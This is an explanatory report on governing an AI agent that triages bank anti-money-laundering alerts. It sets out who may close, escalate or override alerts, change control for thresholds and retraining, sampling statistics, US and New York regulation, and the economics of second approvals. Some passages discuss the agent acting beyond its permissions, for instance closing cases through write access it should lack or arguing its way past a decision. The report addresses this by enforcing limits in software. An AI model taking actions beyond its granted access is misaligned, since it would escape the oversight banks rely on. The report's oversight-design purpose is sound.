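The system's confidence is the only one of the five that comes from the agent itself. An agent may be just as confident when it has misread a file as when it has read it correctly, so a high score is a poor reason to send an alert to someone more junior. A low score is still a good reason to send it to someone more senior, so a bank could let confidence raise the level of review but never lower it.

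It also matters whether the analyst overriding the agent is more or less suspicious than the agent, but the published designs contain little on this. They mostly sort actions by impact and reversibility and don't give separate rules for the two cases.

These variables will often indicate different authority levels, as they did for the €184,000 payment. The safest rule is to use the highest level that any of them indicates. If a bank averages them, an agent's high confidence and a small payment can offset a grave suspicion. Hsu and colleagues use similar logic when they grade the evidence for an agent's reliability. Their overall grade is the lowest of its four component grades, so strong evidence in one area can't hide weak evidence in another.

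### Why closing against advice needs tighter limits

An analyst who wrongly escalates a case wastes some hours of an investigator's time, but if the analyst wrongly closes it against the agent's advice, no investigator sees it and the mistake is likely to stay hidden.

At the invented bank, 240 of the 1,000 alerts that the agent recommended escalating deserved a report, compared with 60 of the 9,000 it recommended closing. An analyst who closes an alert against the agent's recommendation is therefore closing one from the group that contains most of the real cases.

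An employee might wrongly close an alert to clear the queue, or because a launderer has bribed or threatened them. A launderer would have no reason to pressure an employee to escalate too many alerts.

An analyst should therefore be able to escalate a case against the agent's advice without permission, but should need a second approval to close one against its advice. The same limit should apply if the agent recommends escalation and the analyst chooses to keep monitoring the customer, the middle option in the design by Torres and colleagues. Monitoring also keeps the case from an investigator, so an analyst could otherwise choose it to avoid needing the second approval.

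Escalation can become too easy, though. If the invented bank's analysts escalated one in ten of the 9,000 alerts that the agent would close, the investigators' caseload would rise from 1,000 to 1,900. They would have about half as long for each case, including the 240 that the agent had correctly picked out. Analysts worried about blame have a strong reason to escalate, because someone else then makes the decision.

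Investigators can hand a problem to someone else by filing a suspicious activity report (SAR). Banks have reason to over-report because they fear criticism and because, according to FFIEC, US law protects them from civil liability for the SARs they file, even voluntary ones below the reporting threshold. But the law doesn't require a report of every odd pattern. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) explains that the usual test of knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect also applies to structuring. Excessive suspicion can harm customers too. Sardine describes wrongly flagged customers who face slow payments or lose their accounts.

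The remedy is to ask analysts for a reason when they escalate, without making them get permission. The analyst could write one sentence naming a fact that the agent missed or misread, or a question that its summary left open. "Terrace closed since early June" would be enough, but "Seems unusual" would only repeat what the investigator already knows from the alert. Investigators should also tell analysts how their escalations turned out, or the analysts will have no way to improve.

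### Who may do what

The table below combines the published designs with the legal duties and examination practice described earlier. No regulator has endorsed or tested it. In the table, the senior analyst is the employee who carries out Level 2 investigations, and high-risk alerts are those the bank has marked in advance for their severity.

| Act | Analyst | Senior analyst | Compliance officer | Independent tester | Examiner |
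|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a recommended closure | Yes, for ordinary alerts | Yes, including high-risk alerts | Yes | No, but samples closures | No, but may sample closures |
| Reject a recommended closure and escalate | Yes, alone, with a reason | Yes | Yes | No, but reports errors found | No, but raises errors with management |
| Close against advice to escalate | May propose only | Yes, for ordinary alerts that a colleague proposes to close | Yes, for any alert that a colleague proposes to close | No, but samples these heavily | No, but may sample these |
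| File a SAR | No, escalates instead | Investigates and recommends | Decides and files, or delegates | No | No, but may find that the bank should have filed |
| Exempt a customer | May propose | May propose | Approves other people's proposals through change control | No, but checks the exemption list | No, but checks the controls |
| View records | Assigned alerts and those customers' histories | All alerts and cases | All compliance records | All, read-only, without the officer choosing them | Those needed for the examination |

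"Close against advice" means closing an alert without the investigation the agent recommended. A senior analyst who investigates and finds nothing has followed the advice, and sends the findings to the officer or the officer's delegate as usual.

The agent has no column because it can only read, draft and recommend, as in the example by Hsu and colleagues. The tester has wide access but cannot decide cases, because a tester who reopened and decided them would be checking their own work the following year.

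The examiner's column follows the procedures in FFIEC's manual fairly closely. FFIEC tells examiners to follow an alert through the entire process, sample decisions to file and not to file, check whether those decisions are supported and reasonable, and look for reportable activity that the bank missed. FFIEC expects the bank's own procedures to name the people or departments that manage alerts, decide whether to file, and file, but it leaves the finer division between junior and senior staff to the bank.

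In the restaurant case, the agent recommends closing the alert, but the analyst knows that the terrace is shut, so she rejects the recommendation and records why. She doesn't need anyone's permission to do this. A senior analyst investigates, finds that card takings stayed flat while cash rose, and recommends filing a suspicious activity report (SAR). The compliance officer agrees and files it.

If the analyst hadn't known about the terrace, she could have closed the alert alone, and nothing in the table would have prevented that mistake. The table lets an analyst act on what she notices, but the bank still depends on her to notice it and on the tester to find some of what she misses.

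The other alert concerns a retired teacher whose account receives $310,000 and sends $295,000 to an unfamiliar company two days later. The agent recommends escalating because money that passes quickly through an account can be a sign of laundering. The analyst searches the bank's mortgage records, finds that the teacher has just sold one house and bought another, and wants to close the alert.

The system lets her propose the closure but not complete it. A senior analyst opens the mortgage file, confirms that the company handled the purchase and that the amounts match, and approves the closure. The record shows both names and the document they relied on. This takes the bank perhaps ten extra minutes and avoids a full investigation of a harmless customer. If the teacher were a senator, the bank would have marked the alert as high-risk and the proposal would have gone to the compliance officer.

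If the analyst also asks the bank to exempt the teacher from future alerts of this type, the officer should refuse. A house purchase explains one pair of payments but is no reason to ignore the next pair.

### What makes a right real

A bank's permission table may not reflect who can approve or override decisions in practice. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

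Permissions therefore belong in the software as well as the policy. An agent instructed not to close cases might still close one if its account has access to the closing function, but it can't if the function is missing. Hsu and colleagues list omitting such functions as one of their controls, and give the example of a policy that specifies read-only access while the agent's credentials allow it to write. A tester can find such a mismatch by trying the forbidden action in a safe copy of the system.

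*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a design proposal by employees of the company SuperAgentX AI, describes how software could enforce the finer distinctions. A rule engine receives each request as four facts: who is asking, what they want to do, which record it concerns and in what circumstances. It returns a decision and any obligations attached to it. If an analyst asked to close the teacher's alert against advice, the engine could allow it on condition that a senior analyst approves and the system logs both names. Because the engine is separate from the agent, the agent can't change the decision with a persuasive argument.

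Recorded reasons let a later reader check whether someone used a right properly. US banks don't have to document a decision not to file, and Darley Steide, a compliance specialist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told them to update policies that demand too much time or documentation for these decisions (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). A bank can follow that advice and still record the reasons that matter. For a routine closure, the agent's evidence and the analyst's name may be enough. For a closure against advice, both people should record which fact changed their minds. In the system Fatouros and colleagues propose, nobody can edit an entry afterwards, so a correction becomes a new entry that points to the old one.

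The rule against approving one's own work must apply to the person, whatever role they are filling. A senior analyst who proposes closing an alert on Monday and stands in for the compliance officer on Tuesday must not be able to approve that proposal. Likewise, an officer who wants to close a high-risk alert against the agent's advice should need a colleague's agreement, even if that colleague is more junior.

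Small banks may not have enough staff to divide these rights between an analyst and an officer. The FFIEC accepts that one employee may review the monitoring reports, research the activity and complete the suspicious activity report (SAR). A bank in this position could ask a trained manager from another department to approve closures that go against the AI's advice, or have an outside tester review all of those closures each quarter. The quarterly review is weaker because the closures have already taken effect.

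The bank should name a deputy before an officer is absent and give the delegation an end date. Otherwise, alerts wait until the officer returns while the SAR deadline keeps running, or the officer lends somebody a password and the log shows the wrong name. In the design by Fatouros and colleagues, each permission record has an expiry time, and a component that inherits permissions may receive fewer than the original but never more. The same rule would suit a deputy, who might have authority to file SARs but not to approve exemptions.

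Employees also need a way to challenge a decision without their superior being able to block it. If a senior analyst refuses to close an alert, it goes to investigation and little harm follows. It is harder when an analyst still believes an alert is suspicious after a senior analyst has dismissed it. The analyst should be able to send the alert to the compliance officer once without the senior analyst's consent, and the officer should record an answer. Disputes with the officer must go directly to internal audit or a committee of the board.

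### Whether a person should approve every alert

The best argument for having a person approve every alert is that a closure is usually the last decision anyone makes about it, so if the agent closes the alert alone, perhaps no person will ever see it. An agent can also repeat one mistake quickly. If it starts treating every new terrace as an explanation for cash, it could close hundreds of alerts overnight, whereas analysts reading them might notice the pattern within hours. Sardine points out that when a person rules on every recommendation, the bank can also keep comparing the agent's judgement with a human one.

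A weakness of this argument is that people can click to approve work without reviewing it. Hsu and colleagues would move a T2 agent to T3 if people approved its work by reflex. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that too many approval requests lead people to approve mechanically, while too few may mean that people get involved only after an irreversible step. The paper treats the right balance as an unsolved research problem. MetricStream, which argues against reviewing everything, admits that even a well-designed summary is easy to accept without scrutiny.

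One argument for automatic closure is that it would free analysts to review fewer cases more closely. At the invented bank, spending five minutes on each of the 9,000 recommended closures would take 750 hours a month. Analysts could review 500 of them for 45 minutes each in half that time. An analyst with five minutes mostly reads what the agent wrote, but 45 minutes is enough to go back to the account history and look for what the agent left out.

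*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about programming agents, that reviewing everything appears to treat cases equally but reduces the scrutiny each one gets. It cites an experiment in which targeted escalation improved the detection of real problems by about 15 per cent over blanket oversight, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. That supports concentrating people's attention, but software reviewers have help that banks lack, because faulty code may fail a test or crash, whereas a wrongly closed alert gives no such sign.

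Automatic closure can also be more honest than reflexive human approval. A bank that admits nobody reviews certain alerts has to show that the agent handles them well, whereas a bank that relies on reflexive approval may never test this. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a T4 system with tested safeguards may be safer than a T3 system that depends on an unreliable human.

Its supporters have to concede that some wrong closures will take effect without any person seeing them, and that a sample will miss most of these. Their case also depends on the "low-risk" label being right. MetricStream expects an agent's exception rules to catch errors in the work delegated to it, but those rules won't help if the agent wrongly classifies a case as ordinary and so raises no exception.

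Singapore's proposed Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime includes an option between these positions. Fintech News Singapore reports that its software can allow an action but flag it for monitoring, as well as execute it automatically, reject it or send it for human review. Under the flagging option, a bank could let low-risk closures take effect and flag them all for possible sampling. The Monetary Authority of Singapore published the framework in July 2026, but it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

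Automatic closure is defensible for a narrow type of alert if the bank has first tested the agent against people who decided the same alerts without seeing the agent's advice. Sardine recommends that the agent work alongside compliance officers for a trial period before live use, and a bank could run the test then. Afterwards, the reviewers of the sample should also decide before they see the agent's answer, and the officer should be able to switch automatic closure off the same day. A bank that hasn't run this test should keep its analysts on every alert, since it can't yet tell what it would lose without them.

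Sanctions alerts are a poor place to start because even an unknowing breach can bring penalties. Sardine's agents resolved only about 55 per cent of the more complex work, such as sanctions screening and negative-news reviews, and people handled the rest.

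## Who may change the rules, thresholds and models

At most banks, the analysts who clear alerts can't change the settings that produce them. Wrongly closing an alert makes the bank miss one case, but raising a threshold too far makes it miss every similar case from then on. A tester who samples closed files won't find those cases, because the system never issued alerts for them.

Analysts also have a motive to loosen the rules, because fewer alerts shorten their queue. Few would do it dishonestly, but a launderer who bribed an analyst would gain far more from one entry on the exemption list than from one closed alert.

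Even honest analysts see only part of the evidence. They know how often a rule flags harmless customers, because they read those alerts all day, but they never see the suspicious customers it misses. US bank regulators described a similar bias in guidance that they issued in 2011 and have since replaced. FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the version that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted in 2017, warns that people who use a model rarely challenge results that benefit them, and that they concentrate on whatever affects their own measured performance. An analyst whose manager counts closures per hour will complain about a rule that produces too many alerts, but probably not about one that produces too few.

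When banks keep analysts away from the settings, errors that analysts notice can go uncorrected. The analyst in the restaurant case knows that the AI agent accepts a terrace as an explanation for cash without checking whether the terrace is open. If she can't get that corrected, she and her colleagues will have to catch the same mistake by hand every month. The people who can correct it may be programmers who have never read an alert, and a request to them may wait for months. Analysts who get no answer tend to find their own solution, such as closing every alert of a certain kind without investigating it, which in effect applies an unlisted exemption.

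A bank can use most of what its analysts know by giving them the right to propose changes and get an answer. The analyst would attach the proposal to the alert that prompted it, and the rule's owner would have to accept or refuse it by a set date and give a reason. The 2011 guidance described this kind of questioning as valuable because it makes a model's developers explain and justify their assumptions.

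Analysts may escalate a single case without permission, but they need approval to make a rule stricter, because a stricter rule can add thousands of alerts to everybody's queue. A bank can reasonably give this approval faster than approval to loosen a rule.

### What counts as a rule change

In older monitoring systems, the rules were mostly thresholds and lists. An AI agent adds other things that affect how the bank handles future cases, and some of them don't look like rules.

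| What changes | Example | Why people miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Flag a business when its monthly cash is 50 per cent above its usual level, instead of 25 | Several small rises can add up to a large one |
| Exemption list | Stop cash alerts for the restaurant | It looks like a decision about one customer |
| Matching tolerance | Flag a payment only if the name is 90 per cent similar to one on a sanctions list, instead of 85 | It is a technical setting, often in a separate system |
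| Confidence level for automatic closure | Let the agent close an alert when it is 90 per cent confident, instead of 95 | The number of alerts stays the same, but people see fewer of them |
| Agent's instructions | "Keep summaries short and leave out routine payments" | It reads like a preference about style |
| Reference documents | A new edition of the policy that the agent consults | The document's owner may not know that the agent uses it |
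| Vendor's model | The vendor replaces the language model behind the agent | Nobody at the bank did anything |
| Retraining | A model learns from the analysts' decisions last quarter | Somebody with authority made each of those decisions |

A bank can test for a rule change by asking whether the new version of a system might treat an alert differently from the current one, given the same facts. Anyone can answer that for a fixed threshold by reading the setting, but for an agent the bank has to run the same cases through both versions several times each, because a language model may give different answers to the same question.

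That comparison requires records of what the agent saw. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues ways of joining a language model to a program that applies explicit rules, and all of them include such records. The system stores every answer from the model with its date, the instructions, the model used and the inputs, so that somebody can replay the run.

Some changes need less scrutiny than others. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions doesn't require a month of testing. But the person who wrote a change shouldn't decide whether it is minor, since an instruction to shorten summaries could lead the agent to leave out the payment that would have made an analyst suspicious.

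### How analysts can change the system without anyone's approval

Retraining needs particular care because it can turn a series of authorised decisions into an unauthorised rule. Suppose that over one summer the bank's model recommends escalating 100 alerts about restaurants, of which 20 deserve a report. The analysts are short of time and propose closing 60 of the 100 alerts. A senior analyst, equally short of time, approves each closure, including nine that deserved a report.

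In September the bank retrains the model on the summer's dispositions and treats every closure as a correct answer. The next summer, the model recommends closing most alerts of this kind and the analysts agree, so the bank has relaxed its monitoring of restaurants without anyone proposing or approving the change. The number of overrides also falls, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement.

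The retraining also removes a safeguard. Closing an alert against the system's advice required two people, but once the system recommends closing, one analyst can do it alone. The next round of training will include even more closures of restaurant alerts, each of which seems to confirm the earlier ones.

FFIEC recognises that some monitoring systems adapt over time, and warns against treating a customer's own history as the standard of normal behaviour. Its example is a cheque-cashing business that deposits large sums of cash. Such a business would normally withdraw cash to pay its customers, so the deposits are odd, but a system that compares the business only with its own past will not flag them. A model that learns from analysts' past dispositions can make the same mistake, by treating what analysts usually did as what they should have done.

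The remedy is to treat each retrained model as a proposal. The bank keeps the old version running, has someone decide a random sample of the training cases again without seeing the original decisions, and compares both versions on cases with known answers. The 2011 guidance similarly called for banks to compare an adjusted model and the original against actual outcomes, and to expect further work if the adjusted model did no better. This comparison is easier for loans, because a lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. For alerts, the bank has to use a careful second review in place of the actual outcome.

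An agent that looks up similar past cases is harder to control, because its memory changes whenever somebody closes an alert, so there is no retraining date on which to stop and test it. In one design that Handschuh and colleagues describe, the language model may propose what to remember, but explicit rules decide what enters the memory, what replaces an older entry and what comes out. A bank could use such a rule to admit only cases that a second person has confirmed.

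### Change control from request to installation

Suppose the invented bank, with its 10,000 alerts a month, has a rule that flags any business whose monthly cash deposits are 25 per cent above their usual level. The analysts say most of these alerts are harmless and ask to raise the threshold to 50 per cent.

The request should state the reason, the customers affected and the expected effect on both alerts and reports. If the reason is that the team can't keep up, the request should state this so the reviewer can ask whether hiring two people would be better than losing the alerts.

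The bank then tests the new threshold on the last year's transactions and finds that it would have removed 2,500 alerts a month, a quarter of the total. This test matters even more if a language model drafted the new rule. In the system that Handschuh and colleagues use, software checks a drafted rule against a set of cases before and after the change and lists which cases newly fail and which newly pass. A person then decides whether to adopt the rule.

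Counting the lost alerts doesn't show how many of them mattered, so reviewers need to read a sample. Banks often call this testing above and below the line. For this proposal, there are three groups of customers to sample:

- Customers above 50 per cent, who would still produce alerts. If hardly any deserve a report, the rule may be looking for the wrong thing and a new threshold won't help.
- Customers between 25 and 50 per cent, whose alerts would disappear. This sample measures the cost of the change.
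- Customers just below 25 per cent, who produce no alerts now. If some of them deserve a report, the existing threshold is already too high.

The reviewers should read the files without seeing what the analysts decided. Counting how many alerts between 25 and 50 per cent led to a SAR last year would be quicker, but the count would leave out every alert that analysts wrongly closed, and the bank would be treating those mistakes as evidence that the alerts were harmless.

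After the sampling, someone with no stake in the result reviews the evidence. The analysts want a shorter queue, the compliance officer may want a smaller budget, and the person who built the rule may want to defend it. The reviewer should be able to rerun the test, choose a different sample and send the proposal back.

The compliance officer or a senior manager then decides whether to approve, reject or modify the proposal. They could, for example, raise the threshold to 35 per cent, or raise it only for customers the bank has known for ten years. They should record how many reports the bank expects to lose, because they are accepting that loss on the bank's behalf.

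Someone other than the author or approver installs the change, and the software should enforce this. The 2011 guidance called for banks to let only approved people alter a model's code and to log every change for later audit. The installer should also check that the version going live is the one the reviewers tested. For an agent, that means the same model, instructions, reference documents and access to records, since a difference in any of them could make the test irrelevant.

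### What a sample of 200 can show

The reviewers draw 200 alerts at random, spread over the past year, from the 2,500 a month that would disappear. They find that four, or 2 per cent, deserved a report. At that rate, the bank would lose about 50 reports a month.

The change would remove 2,500 alerts a month, a quarter of this bank's total, including 50 of the 300 that warrant a report. If analysts spend five minutes on each alert, they would save about 208 hours a month. The bank would lose one report for roughly every four hours saved, which is hard to justify.

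The estimate of 50 is rough because four is a small number, and another random sample of 200 might easily have contained two or seven. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 14 to 125 reports a month, and the officer should see that range as well as the estimate.

Even if the reviewers had found no alerts that deserved a report, a sample of 200 could not have established that the change loses nothing. If a share *p* of the alerts deserves a report, the chance that 200 random alerts include none is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. For *p* = 1.5 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent, and it is lower for larger shares. Statisticians would therefore take 1.5 per cent as the highest share that the sample leaves reasonably possible.

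When a random sample of *n* cases contains no hits, the upper limit on the true share, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). Here the limit is 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. Across 2,500 cases, the bank could still be losing up to about 38 reports a month, or one in eight of those it should be filing.

| Alerts reviewed | Deserved a report | Best estimate of reports lost per month | Could be as high as |
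|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 50 | about 125 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | about 38 |
| 750 | 0 | 0 | about 10 |

To bring the upper limit down to ten, the reviewers would need to check 750 alerts and find no hits, which would take about 560 hours at 45 minutes each. That is a lot for one test, but the change would save 208 hours a month, so the bank would recover the time within three months. A bank that says it can't spare the time for the larger sample is probably ignoring the hours it will save.

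The reviewers should also read the four cases closely. If one of them involved payments to a terrorist group, the officer might reject the change whatever the percentages. If all four were businesses less than a year old, the bank might keep the 25 per cent threshold for new businesses and raise it for the rest. Because four cases can share a feature by chance, the reviewers would first have to draw a new sample of older businesses and check that it contains fewer cases worth reporting.

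A sample of past alerts cannot show how launderers will behave after the threshold changes. Someone who learns the new threshold, perhaps from an employee, can raise a business's cash by 45 per cent and stay below it.

### Monitoring, reversal and emergencies

Once the bank raises the threshold, it stops learning about the customers between 25 and 50 per cent. It could keep learning by sending a random one in 20 of the suppressed alerts to a reviewer, or 125 a month. In four months the reviewers would have read 500, more than twice the original sample, all from after the change.

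The officer should decide before installation what result would justify reversing the change, because a manager who has already cut the team to match the smaller queue will find reasons to dismiss a bad result as coincidence.

To reverse a rule change, the bank has to restore the old setting, which is the easy part, and run the old rule over the period when the change was in force to find the alerts the new setting missed. After three months, that would be about 7,500 alerts at once, so the reversal plan has to provide staff to review them as well as a saved copy of the old settings. Reversing a change to an AI agent may be harder. If the agent has learned from cases it closed after the change, the bank also has to remove those cases from the agent's memory. If the vendor has withdrawn the old language model, there may be no earlier version to restore.

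For that reason, a bank that buys its agent should have a contract that gives it notice before the vendor changes the model, the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one, and a way to keep working if the vendor withdraws the product. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to have a plan for when a vendor's model is no longer available, and were to expect vendors to monitor their own models and disclose the results. The guidance also allowed for cases where a bank never sees the vendor's code and has to test the product from outside, by varying the inputs and comparing the results with those of other methods.

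Some changes can't wait for the full procedure. If an agent starts closing every alert after a faulty update on a Friday night, the officer on duty has to be able to switch off automatic closure without prior approval and explain the decision on Monday. This emergency power should cover changes that send more cases to people, and each change should lapse after a few days unless the bank approves it in the normal way.

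Loosening a rule can seem just as urgent. A data error might record every deposit twice and produce 8,000 false alerts overnight. Suppressing the overnight alerts would also suppress the real ones among them. The bank can instead move the alerts to a separate queue, correct the data and run the rule again, without giving anyone an emergency power to close them.

In their current guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), US regulators accept that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validation is complete, meaning before somebody has checked that it works as intended. In that case the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The 2011 guidance was stricter about exceptions. Staff who controlled model risk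 could grant them temporarily, but other controls, such as a deadline for finishing the validation, had to limit that power.

### What the official texts require

The FFIEC manual, which is guidance, deals most directly with who may change a monitoring system. It tells banks to define clearly, in their policies and procedures, who has authority to set or change expected activity profiles, which describe what a customer or type of account normally does. Editing the restaurant's profile to expect $60,000 of cash a month instead of $40,000 can hide as much as raising a threshold would, because the system will stop treating the difference as unusual.

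Under the manual, changes "generally" need senior approval, which leaves room to delegate small ones. Managers should also test the thresholds periodically, be able to explain why they suit the bank's risks, and check new filters for gaps before installing them. Someone independent should validate the system and check that managers follow the bank's policies on it. The FFIEC has examiners check that the bank limits access to the system and oversees changes to the system's assumptions.

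Other supervisors have adopted similar wording. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates also expects firms to define clearly who may set or change activity profiles, and its *Automated Transaction Monitoring* adds that firms should aim to review their monitoring programme at least once a year.

*Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, usually known as Part 504, is a binding rule from New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) that took effect in January 2017. It applies to banks chartered by the state, the New York branches of foreign banks, and licensed cheque cashers and money transmitters. These firms must have policies to ensure that changes to their monitoring and sanctions screening are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited". They must also test the programme before and after installation, covering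 the data, the logic of the rules and the output.

Part 504 also requires firms to document how they investigate alerts, how they decide which ones lead to a filing or other action, and which departments and individuals are responsible for deciding (Recor, 2021, *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations*). A New York bank that moves some closures from analysts to an agent has therefore changed something the rule requires it to document, and arguably must put the move through its change procedures. Each year, the board or a senior officer must submit a signed finding that the programme complies, and the firm must keep the supporting records for five years.

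The department's original draft would have forbidden firms to change their programmes to avoid or minimise filing SARs, or because they lacked the staff to review the alerts. The final rule dropped this ban and instead requires a firm that has identified a part of its programme as needing material improvement to document the problem and what it is doing about it, and to show the department that record on request.

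The ban would have been hard to apply. Almost any sensible rise in a threshold saves staff time and loses a few reports, so a supervisor would have had to prove which effect the bank intended. Without the ban, Part 504 doesn't expressly stop a bank from cutting its alerts to fit its staff. FFIEC's warning against this is guidance, and it covers only alert volumes tailored "solely" to staffing. The general duty to report suspicious activity still applies, and US authorities have penalised banks over both thresholds and exemption lists.

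The final rule is also looser in other ways. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance* (2016) points out that the listed features of a monitoring programme are required only to the extent that they apply to the firm, and that firms may update their programmes periodically instead of keeping them constantly current. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2017) thought most of the wording reflected existing good practice and saw the annual finding as one of the new parts.

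### What the 2026 guidance on models leaves out

The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the current guidance on models, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. It replaced both the 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) and a 2021 statement on applying that guidance to anti-money-laundering systems.

Both versions depend on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve's covering letter, lists incentives, competence and influence as its requirements. In the 2026 definition, these people are objective experts who evaluate the model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. They need suitable expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organisation to effect change. An analyst who finds a flaw in the agent has some of the expertise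 but usually lacks the standing, so somebody senior must be obliged to act on the analyst's proposal.

The regulators now insist less on keeping a model's validators separate from its developers and users. The 2011 text said that validators should generally have no responsibility for building or using the model and no stake in the result. The 2026 text gives more weight to the rigour of the review than to the bank's organisational structure. That flexibility may help a small team with one excellent reviewer, but it is riskier for alert thresholds, because almost everyone in a compliance department benefits from a shorter alert queue.

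SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The regulators say they won't criticise a bank for not following it, but they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also leaves out much of what this kind of bank needs to control. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving, and simple deterministic rules, which give a fixed result with no statistical or economic theory behind them. The invented bank's 25 per cent threshold and exemption list are probably such rules. The agent's instructions, its reference documents and the vendor's new language model are excluded as part of agentic AI. The guidance does cover a conventional statistical model that scores customers for risk, including when the bank retrains it on analysts' decisions.

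The regulators say that a bank's own risk management should determine the right controls for tools outside the guidance, so a bank shouldn't treat the exclusion as permission to leave them uncontrolled. FFIEC's expectations about thresholds and access still apply, as does Part 504 in New York. As of April 2026, the agencies also planned to request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

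### When overrides mean that the model is wrong

The 2011 guidance treated overrides as evidence about the model. It said that people will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse the output of virtually any model, and that each override meant the model had either failed to perform as intended or reached one of its limits. Banks were to examine the reasons for overrides and track how they turned out. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved the results, was "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment".

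SR 26-2 does not discuss overrides. It calls for banks to monitor whether a model performs as expected, compare its output with real outcomes and listen to users. A bank could track overrides as part of that work, but one that wrote its procedures from the new text alone could easily leave them out.

That would be a loss, because overrides are among the few signs of a bad recommendation that a bank gets without running a separate test. Suppose the invented bank's analysts escalate 300 of the 9,000 alerts that the agent recommended closing, and investigators find that 30 of them deserved a report. That is one in ten, compared with one in 150 among all the recommended closures. The analysts are clearly noticing something that the agent misses. If 12 of the 30 written reasons mention premises that had closed or moved, the bank can request a specific change to the agent, so that it checks whether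 a business is still trading before it accepts trade as an explanation for cash.

The override rate alone doesn't show whether the analysts or the model were right. Analysts may often override a good model because they distrust it or fear blame, and may seldom override a bad one because they accept whatever it recommends. So the bank has to look at results, as the 2011 guidance called for. This is fairly easy when analysts escalate cases against the agent's advice, because an investigator examines each one. When analysts close cases against its advice, nobody checks them unless a tester reopens a sample.

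Managers should also avoid setting a target for the override rate. Analysts can meet a low target by agreeing with the agent more often, and the bank would then lose evidence it needs to correct the model.

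## What theory predicts about second approvals and override limits

Banks ask for a second approval because they assume two people catch more mistakes than one. According to economic theory, whether this is true depends mainly on which decision needs the second person's consent and whether the two people make the same mistakes.

### Requiring two consents or one

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared ways of choosing investment projects when every reviewer makes errors. A reviewer accepts a project with probability *p*, which is higher for good projects than for bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two reviewers both accept it. In a polyarchy, one acceptance is enough, because a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other.

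If two reviewers judge independently and each accepts a project with probability *p*, both accept with probability *p*². Both reject with probability (1 − *p*)², so at least one accepts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². For *p* = 0.6, the probability that both accept is 0.36, and the probability that at least one accepts is 0.84. Requiring two consents therefore stops more bad projects, but also more good ones.

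At a bank, reviewers accept or reject the closure of an alert. The invented bank's AI agent recommends closing 9,000 alerts a month, of which 60 deserve a report. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reviewer catches 40 per cent of those 60 and objects needlessly to 5 per cent of the 8,940 correct closures. The probability *p* that the reviewer accepts a closure is then 0.6 if it is wrong and 0.95 if it is correct.

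| Who must agree before an alert closes | Wrong closures left | Needless objections |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 36 | 447 |
| Two independent reviewers, both | 21.6 | 872 |
| Three independent reviewers, all | 13 | 1,275 |
| Two independent reviewers, either one | 50.4 | 22 |

When both reviewers must agree, the second catches another 14.4 wrong closures and adds 425 needless objections, or about 29 for each catch, compared with 19 for the first reviewer. The ratio gets worse with each reviewer because there are fewer wrong closures left to find but almost as many harmless alerts to misjudge. The second reviewer also has to read the 8,529 files that the first one approved. At five minutes each, that takes 711 hours, or 49 hours per catch, not counting the time investigators spend on the extra cases.

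To decide whether this is worthwhile, Sah and Stiglitz consider only cases where the two reviewers disagree, since the two rules treat all other cases alike. The reviewers disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). At the invented bank, they would disagree about 29 of the wrong closures and 849 of the correct ones. The bank should keep these cases open if one more report is worth at least about 29 needless investigations.

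The case for a second approval is much clearer for the 1,000 alerts that the agent recommends escalating, because 240 of them deserve a report. If the reviewers had the same rates there, they would disagree about 115 alerts that deserved a report and 72 that didn't. This supports requiring a second approval only to close an alert against the agent's advice.

A later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), added committees and weighed the gain from more evaluations against their cost. The invented bank could send its split cases to a third reviewer and follow the majority. That would leave about 39 wrong closures and only 65 needless objections. But compared with using one reviewer, the bank would more than double the reading and catch three fewer wrong closures.

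### When an objection needs permission

Now suppose the bank reverses the rule. One analyst reviews each recommended closure, and an objection counts only if an officer agrees. The analyst correctly objects to 24 of the 60 wrong closures, and the officer agrees 70 per cent of the time. Corrections fall from 24 to 16.8, so 43.2 wrong closures take effect, compared with 36 if the analyst could override alone.

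Seventy per cent may be too high. If the officer judged each file afresh and was no better at it than the analyst, there would be only 9.6 corrections, as in the last row of the table. The officer might also favour the AI's answer over the analyst's. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, suggests that untrained overseers may be especially prone to automation bias when they choose between an AI's answer and a colleague's.

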